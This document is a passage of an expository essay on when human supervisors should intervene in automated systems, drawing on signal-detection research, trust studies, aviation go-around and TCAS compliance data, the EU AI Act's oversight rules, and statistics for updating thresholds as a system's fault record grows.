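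Wartime radar operators also showed the decline, so it isn't just a laboratory effect. But Klein and Feltmate caution that many experiments are unrealistic, partly because researchers design tasks to produce enough false alarms to estimate d′ reliably. The finding that a decline occurs applies to trained staff better than any particular estimate of its size or explanation of its cause.

### Trust and self-confidence

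A supervisor who can take over has to compare the system's ability with their own. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this in 1994, using a simulated pasteurisation plant that people could run automatically or by hand. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) reports that people in that study were more likely to rely on the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence. Bonnie Muir and Moray (1996) also used a simulated pasteurisation plant and found that operators used automation they trusted and monitored it less.

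Supervisors are right to make this comparison, because the best threshold for a takeover depends on their own failure rate. But they can set the threshold badly if they misjudge their own reliability or the system's. In the earlier takeover example, a supervisor who fails 5% of the time but believes the figure is 1% would take over at a fault probability of 3% instead of 7%. Needless takeovers would rise from about 220 to 590, and the number of those that go wrong would rise from about 11 to 29. Too much trust in the system, which a long clean record can encourage, leads to missed faults instead.

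Mangalindan and Srivastava built a model that predicts interventions from trust and from attention to another task. They had 11 college students supervise a simulated robot that collected items from grocery shelves, while the students also kept a cursor on a moving ball. The robot failed 4% of the time with easy items and 25% with items behind an obstacle. The team gained 3 points for a success, lost 4 for a failure, and got nothing if the student interrupted.

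Under the expected-cost rule, a student should have interrupted only if the probability of failure was above 3/7, or 43%. Even the hard items had a much lower probability of failure, so an interruption was worthwhile only if the student saw a specific sign of trouble. The students still interrupted 9.5% of the time, and each time they did, they fell short of the target score on the tracking task.

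For easy items, the model predicts a less than 3% chance of an interruption, regardless of the student's level of trust. The table shows its predictions for hard items.

| Trust in the robot (out of 10) | Score on the tracking task | Chance of interrupting |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 80% | 13% |
| 3 | 80% | 25% |
| 7 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% |

Students with a low tracking score were probably watching the robot more closely. In an earlier study without the tracking task, the interruption rate was 17.3%. A second task can therefore reduce false alarms, but it may also make the supervisor miss a real fault.

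Average trust was 7.4 after the robot succeeded, 6.6 after it failed and 6.2 after the student interrupted it. Students who already distrusted the robot were more likely to interrupt, which explains part of the difference. But interrupting also prevents the supervisor from seeing a success that might have restored their trust, so needless interventions can lead to more of them.

The researchers then let the robot ask for help with hard items when the model estimated that trust or tracking performance was low. Five new participants interrupted it 16 times, compared with 23 when it never asked. Their median score rose from 57 to 65.75, though five people are too few to show that the method works in general.

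A system in daily use can't keep asking supervisors how much they trust it. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) instead estimated trust from whether people followed a robot's advice, and workload from how long they took to respond. Their system used these estimates to decide how much information to display. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) used data from 51 people supervising simulated search robots to build a model in which trust can rise and fall at different rates. They suggest classifying supervisors into groups with similar reactions, because modeling each person would require too many questions.

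These models predict what a supervisor will do, which is different from what the supervisor should do. A system that only tries to prevent interruptions could lead supervisors to trust it more than its reliability justifies. A safer use of the same data is to show supervisors how often their takeovers have gone wrong alongside how often the system has failed in similar situations. These experiments are a poor guide to how often professionals will intervene, because experienced operators should know their own abilities better than a student who has spent an hour with a simulated robot.

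### Combining one's own judgement with an aid's

A supervisor who combines their own judgment with an alerting device should do better than either alone. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured how much of this benefit people get. In three experiments, 113 people recruited at an Australian university judged whether images of orange and blue dots contained more orange or more blue. An aid with a d′ of 3 gave its verdict before each image appeared, and the researchers told participants it was right 93% of the time.

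People were correct about 84% of the time without the aid and about 90% with it. They would have been correct more often if they had always followed the aid.

If the two sources are independent, the best possible combination has a sensitivity of

d′ = √(d′_person² + d′_aid²)

With about 2 for the person and 3 for the aid, this gives 3.6, but the participants reached only about 2.6. Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants' performance with seven ways of combining the two judgements.

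| Way of combining the judgements | d′ compared with what people achieved |
|---|---|
| Weight each source by its sensitivity | 1.00 higher |
| Weight both equally | 0.92 higher |
| Use the best threshold for each verdict from the aid | 0.69 higher |
| Report a signal if either one does | 0.46 higher |
| Let the more sensitive one decide | 0.29 higher |
| Follow the aid on a random 93% of trials and oneself on the rest | 0.11 higher |
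| Toss a coin when the two disagree | 0.27 lower |

One explanation is again sluggish beta. People moved their threshold in the right direction after each verdict from the aid, but only about half as far as they should have. If the aid is a fault detector, someone who does this will miss faults after a true alert and raise false alarms when the detector is correctly silent.

Another model fitted the data equally well. In it, people who disagree with the aid follow it at random, each with their own fixed probability. The difference matters to designers because overrides contain useful information only if people make them when their own evidence is strong, rather than at random. Bartlett and McCarley favour the threshold explanation because the other one requires people to have no common tendency. They suggest testing whether people override the aid more often when the image is clear.

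In two of the experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, but people did no better than when it gave only a verdict. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either, although participants had 50 practice trials with the aid and learned after every image whether they had been right.

The benchmarks come from a task in which both colours were equally common and both errors equally bad. A trained supervisor may also know when an aid tends to fail, which these participants had no way of learning. But an organisation can't assume that training alone will close the gap, so it should compare its supervisors' decisions with the aid's own on cases where the right answer is known.

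When there is time, software could combine the supervisor's judgment with the aid's. The supervisor would rate how suspicious a case looks before seeing the aid's verdict, and the software would put the two ratings on a common scale and add them. Equal weights would work almost as well as the best ones, giving a d′ of 3.5 instead of 3.6 in this example. In an emergency, the supervisor has no time to enter a rating, so the organisation would have to decide in advance whether the aid may act by itself.

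## Writing the rule and giving authority to stop

An organisation can write its threshold as a fixed trigger, such as "stop the pump if the pressure passes 8 bar", or leave the decision to the supervisor. With a trigger, the organisation works out the threshold in advance, without time pressure, and anyone can check afterwards whether the supervisor obeyed it. A supervisor with discretion can use evidence that whoever wrote the trigger didn't foresee. Airlines have long used fixed triggers and have records of how often crews follow them.

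### Stabilised approaches

An approach to landing is stable if, by a certain height, the aircraft is on the right path at the right speed, with the flaps and landing gear set, suitable thrust and rate of descent, and all checklists finished. That height is often 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If the aircraft doesn't meet the criteria at that height, or stops meeting them lower down, the crew should go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. Crews fly some approaches by hand and others on autopilot, but either way they have to decide whether to stop an approach already under way.

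Crews seldom go around when an approach is unstable. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, report that 3.5–4% of approaches are unstable and that only about 3% of those end in a go-around. CAST's *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024), from a US aviation safety partnership, puts the go-around rate below 5%, rising to 18% for "egregious" cases. Crews therefore respond to severity, but their threshold for going around is much higher than the written one.

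To find out why, the 2017 project surveyed 2,340 pilots. Some had both gone around and continued an unstable approach in the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots to describe their latest experience of one or the other.

| | Pilots describing a go-around | Pilots describing a continued approach |
|---|---|---|
| The situation seemed risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
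| Confidence in flying a go-around (1–6) | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Expected the company to support a go-around (1–6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Influence of commercial pressure to land (1–4) | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Influence of pressure from peers to land (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |

The two groups differed mainly in how dangerous the approach seemed to them. The pilots said pressure to land had only a small influence, and both groups were equally confident that they could fly a go-around. However, the events had happened about three years earlier on average, and pilots who had landed safely may have remembered the risk as smaller than it seemed at the time. Even so, these pilots tended to agree that they should not have continued.

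The Aeronautical Journal's *Why pilots sometimes persist when it's safer to stop* (2026) offers another explanation, "cognitive lockup", a tendency to stay with the current task instead of switching to a more urgent one. A colleague's prompt may break this tendency. In the survey, 56% of pilots who went around recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who continued.

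Pilots also thought the trigger was too strict. When asked for their personal limits, they wanted the aircraft on the right path by about 800 feet but believed they could correct its speed and rate of descent as late as 500 feet. They have a point, since most unstable approaches end in an uneventful landing. The trigger also misses many accidents, because just over half of the landings in which an aircraft left the runway followed a fully stable approach. Go-arounds can be dangerous too. Crews report that one in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits.

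Britain's aviation regulator takes a stricter view in *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (UK CAA, 2026), which warns that more crews are continuing unstable approaches, and that doing so makes an adverse event such as a hard landing 80 to 100 times more likely. It adds that crews and airlines can mistake a run of safe landings for evidence that the margin was acceptable. The 80-to-100 figure seems to compare unstable approaches with stable ones, but a crew already on an unstable approach needs to know how the risk of landing compares with the risk of going around from that point.

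The two sources also disagree about how much discretion to allow. Blajev and Curtis suggest letting crews agree before the descent to relax some limits. For example, a company might require a go-around if the aircraft hasn't touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. On a long, dry runway, the crew could extend this to ten seconds, provided the runway exceeded the required landing distance by a set percentage. The CAA keeps the trigger fixed and lets the captain continue only if "a specific, identifiable hazard" makes a go-around riskier. Schedule pressure doesn't count, and busy airspace alone normally doesn't either.

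Both proposals leave less to decide in the last minute before landing, when the crew is busiest. Blajev and Curtis expect pilots to obey a more realistic rule more often, which is plausible, but they wanted an operational trial before the industry adopted their new guidelines. The CAA is wary of the common practice of using a lower gate in clear weather, because good visibility doesn't slow the aircraft and a later check leaves less time to go around.

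Exceptions can also make a trigger unclear. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin* describes a crew that corrected a wrong flap setting late in an unstable approach and landed uneventfully. The airline's procedures did not make clear when a crew that had come out of cloud could continue an unstable approach down to 500 feet.

### Collision avoidance after Überlingen

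Pilots have almost no discretion when their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, gives an instruction. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb, descend or level off if there is a risk of collision. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so one crew climbs while the other descends.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. Learmount writes that an air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they had started to do so when they received a TCAS instruction to climb. The controller then told them again to descend, and they kept descending. The 757's crew immediately followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

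The Tupolev's crew had two conflicting instructions and no clear international rule about which to follow. The German investigators criticised this ambiguity and found that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted the rules differently (FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*). US rules already gave TCAS priority over the controller. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, therefore considers it unfair to blame the Russian pilots and notes that two airliners carrying 677 people had nearly collided over Japan in very similar circumstances 17 months earlier.

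The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the rules, has since removed the ambiguity. As the pilots' group OPSGROUP explains, crews must follow the TCAS instruction unless something more dangerous, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft.

The case for removing discretion is stronger here than for landings, because a crew that disobeys TCAS can make it dangerous for the other crew to obey, while a crew that continues an unstable approach mainly endangers its own aircraft. The pilots also have only seconds to act and may not know what the other crew is about to do, whereas the two TCAS units have already coordinated a solution.

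Even this rule doesn't guarantee obedience. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to see how pilots responded.

| Response to the first TCAS instruction | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 16% |
| In the opposite direction | 34% | 18% |
| Stronger than instructed | 4% | 11% |

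The eight-second test is too strict. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, point out that ICAO allows pilots five seconds to react, and that an aircraft in level flight needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. A pilot who took the full five seconds would therefore narrowly fail despite doing everything right. The 12-second figures are fairer, though they cover only instructions that lasted that long, and even in those figures almost a fifth of aircraft were moving the wrong way. The later study also found that aircraft passed each other with more vertical distance when pilots obeyed.

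Neither study examined why pilots disobeyed, but EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* gives some reasons from a survey of 3,800 pilots. The pilots reported not following 15% of instructions, most often because they could see the other aircraft. The rate measured by radar is much higher, perhaps because pilots don't always realise that they responded too slowly or too weakly.

Pilots also get little practice. The radar data contained one instruction per 6,567 flight hours, so someone who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years. Two thirds of the instructions were to level off. TCAS often gives these when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned height and the controller has already separated the traffic correctly, so they can seem like false alerts to the crew. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of instructions in congested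 airspace and another that uses the autopilot to help crews follow them.

### Incentives and blame

Supervisors respond to the consequences they face, which may differ from the consequences for everyone else. When someone stops a production line needlessly, it is obvious that there was a delay and who caused it. A missed fault is rarer, may come to light weeks later, and may be hard to trace to one supervisor. Output targets therefore tend to raise the threshold for intervening. Fear of blame lowers it when a missed fault is easy to trace. A missed fault can even lead to prosecution, as it did for an Uber test driver after a fatal crash in 2018.

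The table shows the effect in the 10,000-action example, where a missed fault is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The first three supervisors have a d′ of 2, and each chooses the threshold that is best for them personally. The last supervisor follows a fixed trigger that ignores some of the evidence, which reduces d′ to 1.5.

| Supervisor | Steps in if the probability of a fault exceeds | Faults caught | False alarms | Total cost |
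|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears the full cost of both errors | 2% | 74 | 890 | 2,170 |
| Gets the blame for only one missed fault in ten | 17% | 31 | 63 | 3,510 |
| Bears only a tenth of the cost of a false alarm | 0.2% | 96 | 4,200 | 4,380 |
| Follows the best fixed trigger | – | 62 | 1,130 | 3,050 |

The fixed trigger does better than either supervisor with distorted incentives, but much worse than the one who bears the full cost of both errors. It also does worse than the supervisor in the previous section who adjusted too little for rarity and harm (total cost about 2,320). So ordinary errors of judgement don't justify a trigger this crude, but strong pressure to keep the system running might. These comparisons assume that the supervisor obeys the trigger, and airline crews mostly don't obey such triggers.

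A common remedy is to promise that nobody will be punished for stopping. The CAA wants crews to know that a go-around from an unstable approach is "never penalised", and AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) calls for a no-fault policy. This is sensible because reprimanding supervisors for a false alarm gives them a reason to ignore the next warning sign.

However, the pilot survey suggests that the promise isn't enough. Only 3–7% of pilots, depending on the group, said their company reprimanded crews for going around, and most expected its support. Yet nearly all unstable approaches continue to a landing. Reprimanding crews for continuing may not help much either. Between 43% and 50% of pilots said their company did this, and the figure was about the same among those who described a go-around and those who described a landing.

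Authority to stop probably works better when a colleague has a duty to call for a stop. The CAA recommends standard calls for the pilot monitoring the approach and a fixed response from the pilot flying. Blajev and Curtis prefer calls that the monitoring pilot makes every time, even when nothing is wrong. If the pilot speaks only when there is a problem, silence could mean all is well, the pilot hasn't noticed, or a junior pilot is afraid to challenge the captain. They think an automatic alert could be the most effective measure because it doesn't depend on anyone being willing to speak up.

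Managers also need to know whether people follow the rule. In a companion survey of 128 airline managers, those who gave a figure for their own company estimated on average that 34% of unstable approaches ended in a go-around, about ten times the industry rate. More than a third did not agree that they debriefed every crew that broke the policy. A couple of airlines told the project privately that their compliance was close to 100%, so the low rate elsewhere isn't inevitable. Blajev and Curtis recommend setting a compliance target and following up every continued unstable approach without punishing the crew.

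### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

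These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

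A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for self-driving vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulations cover some systems that need a person who can take over on request. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that such a system must check that this person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

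Neither law sets the threshold for intervening. A company could satisfy Article 14 with a supervisor who presses the stop button at a 2% probability of a fault or with one who waits for 50%. The UN handover requirements apply when the vehicle issues a handover request, so they don't specify how readily a driver should take over without one. A single figure wouldn't suit systems as different as recruitment software and medical devices, but organisations can still write down their chosen threshold and the reasons for it.

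### A specimen rule

The rule below is for a hypothetical warehouse where robots carry goods and people walk among them. The distances and times are illustrative. Operators of a real warehouse would calculate them from the robots' braking distance, the supervisors' response times and the consequences of false alarms and missed faults.

Stopping is the default because a stationary robot is usually safe and a needless stop does little harm. Other systems need a different default. For example, a pilot who has passed the decision speed should normally continue the take-off. Restarting requires more authority than stopping because it puts a safely stopped machine back in motion. Remote operators crashed several Tesla robotaxis this way. The log includes cases where the trigger occurred but nobody stopped the robot, so that managers can learn when people are ignoring the trigger.

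| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Stop a robot if it leaves its marked lane, comes within 2 metres of a person without slowing down, or sounds an alert that you cannot explain within 3 seconds. |
| Default in doubt | If you are unsure whether any of these has happened, stop the robot. Let it continue only if stopping would create a specific hazard, such as a blocked fire exit. |
| Who may stop | Anyone on the floor may stop any robot without asking. The company will not discipline anyone for a stop made in good faith, and will deduct the lost time from the shift's output target. |
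| Who may restart | Only the safety engineer on duty may restart the robot, after checking its path and looking for the cause. The manager responsible for output may not. |
| Record | Before the shift ends, the person who stopped the robot writes down what they saw and which trigger applied. The engineer also records every known case in which a trigger applied and nobody stopped the robot, with the reason. |

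## Changing the threshold as the system builds a track record

A written trigger depends on an assumed fault rate, but the actual rate can change as developers fix errors or the system moves to easier or harder work. Supervisors also learn more about the rate as they record how often the system fails. Someone then has to decide whether supervisors should still step in as readily as before.

### How a lower fault rate moves the threshold

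Suppose the fault rate in the 10,000-action example falls from 1% to 0.1%. The supervisor should still step in when the probability of a fault exceeds 2%, but reaching that probability now takes stronger evidence. β rises from about 2 to 20, and the best threshold moves from 1.34 to 2.50 standard deviations above the peak of the normal curve.

| Fault rate | Harm from a missed fault | Best threshold | False alarms | Faults caught | Faults missed | Saving compared with never intervening |
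|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 1.34 | 890 | 74% | 26 | 2,830 |
| 0.3% | 50 | 1.95 | 260 | 52% | 14 | 520 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 2.50 | 60 | 31% | 7 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1.35 | 890 | 74% | 3 | 2,830 |

With the fault rate at 0.1%, missed faults fall from 26 to 7 because there are a tenth as many faults, even though the supervisor catches a smaller share of them (31%). A supervisor who kept the old threshold would miss only about 3 faults but raise 900 false alarms, for a total cost of 1,030 instead of 410.

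The last row shows why a better record doesn't always justify a higher threshold. Organisations tend to give a reliable system more important work, such as driving faster or handling larger payments. If faults become a tenth as common but a missed fault becomes ten times as harmful, the threshold should stay the same.

Supervision also saves less. At a fault rate of 0.1%, with the harm unchanged, the supervisor saves only 90 units per 10,000 actions. If the supervisor's time is worth more than that, the organisation should consider having each person watch more systems.

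### What a clean record proves

If the fault rate is p and the actions are independent, the probability of n actions without a fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so a clean record of n actions rules out fault rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this 3/n rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication, when n is above 30.

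By this rule, 300 fault-free actions put the upper bound at 1%, and 3,000 put it at 0.1%. One fault in n actions raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. The test is hard to pass, because a system with a fault rate of exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 actions without a fault, and a system with a rate of 0.01% has only a 74% chance.

The upper bound is not the best estimate of the fault rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. After 30 clean actions, for example, the bound is 10%. A supervisor who set the threshold for that rate would intervene in 44% of normal actions. If the true rate were 1%, the total cost would be more than twice the minimum.

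Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the record with what people already know. A simple way to do this is

estimated fault rate = (S × p₀ + faults) / (S + n)

where p₀ is the estimate before the record began and S is the number of actions that estimate is worth. The table starts from an estimate of 1% and shows how the same clean record leads to different conclusions.

| Clean actions | Upper bound (3/n) | Estimate if the 1% is worth 100 actions | Estimate if the 1% is worth 1,000 actions |
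|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.25% | 0.77% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.09% |

Some safety researchers worry about this sensitivity to the starting belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that when few or no failures have been observed, detailed assumptions about the fault rate can lead to "dangerously unsound reasoning". It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

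After 3,000 clean actions, it matters little whether a supervisor sets the threshold using the 0.1% bound or the 0.03% estimate of the fault rate. Compared with the estimate, using the bound adds about 27 units of loss per 10,000 actions if the true rate is 0.03%, and saves about 34 if it is 0.1%. Caution matters more when an organisation is deciding whether to remove the supervisor, because nobody would then be there to catch the extra faults if it had underestimated the rate.

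### When the record stops applying

The 3/n rule assumes that past actions are representative of future ones. Ten thousand deliveries along one dry street are weak evidence about deliveries in snow. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* similarly notes that when an update changes a car's machine-learning component, the set of failures that its safety system has to handle also changes. A supervisor who has learned to recognise the old version's faults may therefore be less sensitive to the new version's.

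Redesigns also make track records look better than they should. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) notes that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete. The current design's record then contains no catastrophic failures, however many earlier designs failed.

An old record may still have some value in a new setting. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to a setting where 9% of scenarios are difficult, down from 14%. Even though the new setting is easier, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting count for only as much as about 120 in the new one. If the car has already completed 200 scenarios in the new setting without a failure, the 1,000 old ones raise confidence from 84% to 90%.

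A record earned under supervision also overstates how safe the system would be alone. At a fault rate of 1%, 10,000 actions include 100 faults. The supervisor in the example catches 74 of them, so 26 actions end in harm. Someone who counted only accidents would put the fault rate at 0.26%. If the organisation raised the threshold to match that estimate, missed faults would roughly double, from 26 to 51.

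The organisation should therefore count every intervention that stopped a real fault as a fault. If it can't tell which interventions those were, it can divide the upper bound on the fault rate by the share of faults the supervisor misses. For this supervisor, 3,000 actions without harm would put the upper bound at about 0.4%, rather than 0.1%.

Even that correction may be too generous, because supervisors tend to step in when a situation looks difficult, leaving the system to complete mostly the easier actions alone. Counting only interventions has a different weakness. Google's published takeover figures, for example, depended on the drivers' thresholds for taking over as well as on the software.

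### Complacency

Supervisors can also change how closely they watch a system without changing their threshold for intervening. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this with 40 people in a computer-based flight simulation. Participants tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

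The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the alternating one. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether the routine's reliability was constant or alternating.

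This suggests the participants' attention had moved to their other tasks. Telling such supervisors to act on weaker evidence would not help much, because they could still miss an obvious fault while looking at the fuel gauge. Giving them fewer simultaneous tasks should help more. Varying the reliability of a real system to keep people alert would be a strange policy, though an organisation could vary how often it plants test faults.

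Some people deliberately stop checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that users of AI agents adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One participant examined the agent's work at first but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others did not notice at the time that they were checking less. Experienced users of coding agents may also approve more actions automatically, which can be a sensible response to the agent's track record if they still notice when something goes wrong.

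### The first failure after a long success

The first failure is hard to handle partly because the supervisor has had no practice. In the driving studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, people took one second longer to take over the first time than the next time. Experiments on unannounced drops in reliability show that a long period of success can also change what the supervisor expects.

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 240 students in three such experiments. The students classified ships with help from an automated aid. After each ship, they learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the probability that its next answer would be correct. In one experiment, the aid was right 90% of the time for the first 40 ships. Its accuracy then fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next 40, depending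 on the group, and returned to 90% for the last 80.

Across the experiments, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The latest outcomes also had a large influence. One of the models that Strickland and colleagues tested, the delta rule, produces this pattern:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (latest outcome − old estimate)

Here the outcome is 1 for a fault and 0 for a success, and a is the learning rate. Suppose a supervisor with a learning rate of 0.1 has seen so many successes that the estimated fault rate is close to zero. One fault raises the estimate to 10%. Another 44 successes bring it back down to 0.1%, although 44 successes in a row rule out only fault rates above about 7%. This supervisor would overreact to the fault for a few minutes and then forget it far too soon.

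Other evidence suggests that people often don't react at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) analysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate did not change in 67% of cases. On average, estimates moved about half as far as the Bayesian formula above implies, but those that changed moved about 95% as far.

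Biswas and colleagues caution that people may learn something even when their answer stays the same, since they may round their estimates or not bother to report small changes. This was less likely in the ship experiments, because the scale started at 50% every time and students had to enter a new estimate. In both sets of experiments, though, people looked at every outcome.

Estimates were more likely to change when an outcome was surprising. The first failure after a long run of successes is very surprising, so supervisors who see it will probably take it seriously. The greater dangers are that they aren't looking when it happens, or that they soon conclude from a few successes that the problem has gone.

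### When reliability improves

*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a general finding that people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but the gap between their dependence and the level its reliability warrants also grows.

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had 80 people judge whether images contained more blue or more orange. Participants gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest.

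When the aid disagreed with them, people in the first group became more willing to switch to its answer, by about 2 percentage points per block, while people in the second became less willing, by about 3 points. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, though neither trend was significant by itself. The improving aid went from being no better than chance to being always right, so people using it should have gone from never switching to always switching. Their switching rate rose by only about 10 points. But nobody told them which answers were correct, so they had little chance to learn how good the aid had become. Their stated trust did not change.

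Feedback did not fix this. In Holland and Neyedli (2025), *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, another 80 people did a similar task and saw the correct answer after every image. Those who began with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than those who began with a useless one, and neither group's trust followed the later changes in the aid. In another experiment at the same university, trust did rise when the aid started at 70% and improved, so the useless aid may have started too low for trust to recover.

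People who supervised a poor early version of a system may keep intervening long after faults have become rare. An organisation that introduces a system early should therefore not expect its supervisors to raise their thresholds unprompted as the system improves. The organisation should tell them how the fault rate has changed and which signs no longer justify intervening. Trust ratings are a poor way to check whether supervisors have adjusted, since their behaviour and stated trust can change independently.

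### Detecting a silent decline

A reliable system can also get worse without warning. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how large such a decline must be before people report it. It reanalyses an experiment in which 60 participants checked an automated aid that looked for scratches on smartphone screens.

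Each participant completed 12 scenarios. Each began with at least 60 training trials, in which the aid was right 75% or 90% of the time. In the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Its errors were either false alerts or missed scratches. Participants checked each verdict and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the aid had become less reliable overall.

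Tan and colleagues calculated the size of loss at which there was a 50% chance that someone had reported a failure. After 20 trials, it was 18 points for the aid that started at 75% and 16 points for the one that started at 90%. Both figures are extrapolations, because they are larger than any loss the participants experienced. After 100 trials, the figures were 2.5 and 4.6 points, respectively. The difference between the two aids was statistically clear only at 80 and 100 trials.

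So people who started with the better aid needed a larger loss before they reported a failure. Tan and colleagues suggest that a high starting reliability makes operators dismiss early errors as chance. But the study's fitted curves also show how often people reported a failure when nothing had changed. The table gives the results for a typical participant after 100 trials. For comparison, it includes a simple tally of the aid's errors over those trials, which assumes that errors occur at random. Under this tally, 28 errors count as a failure for the aid that started at 75%, and 15 for the one that started at 90%.

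| Loss of reliability | Started at 75%: participants | Started at 75%: tally | Started at 90%: participants | Started at 90%: tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 28% | 9% | 7% |
| 5 points | 68% | 70% | 55% | 54% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% | 94% | 92% |

The participants did about as well as the tally. They missed many small losses mainly because 100 trials contain too little evidence to detect them reliably. With the aid that started at 75%, they detected more of the 5-point losses but also gave a false report in almost a third of the scenarios where nothing had changed. Across the three sizes of loss, they were right about 76% of the time with that aid and 80% with the better one.

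A 5-point loss is easier to detect in a good aid, because it raises errors from 10 to 15 in 100 rather than from 25 to 30. The participants used this advantage to make fewer false reports instead of catching more losses, so their higher threshold was not simply a mistake. If the tally's threshold were 13 errors instead of 15, it would catch 75% of the 5-point losses in the better aid and give false reports 20% of the time. Both rates would be better than those people achieved with the worse aid.

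The better threshold depends on how often systems decline and how harmful an unnoticed decline would be. In the experiment, two thirds of the scenarios contained a loss, so participants would have done better by reporting more readily. A real system that has worked well for years may decline much less often, so raising the threshold is a reasonable response to its record. But raising it is a mistake if a decline would do serious harm and a false report would only lead to an inspection.

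These participants also knew that the aid might decline, and they checked every verdict. Supervisors who have stopped checking will see fewer errors and take longer to notice a change. Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise the system's recent performance, so that scattered errors are easier to recognise as a trend. A running count of errors would do this, as long as someone still checks a random sample of the system's work.

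### Loosening in stages

Aircraft certification offers a model for raising the threshold gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that an aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime, but perhaps only 1,000 test flights before certification. No test programme could prove that all the later flights will be safe. Regulators can instead ask for enough confidence that flights in the first six months will be safe, when only a few aircraft are flying. The record from those months then supports flying a larger fleet for the next six.

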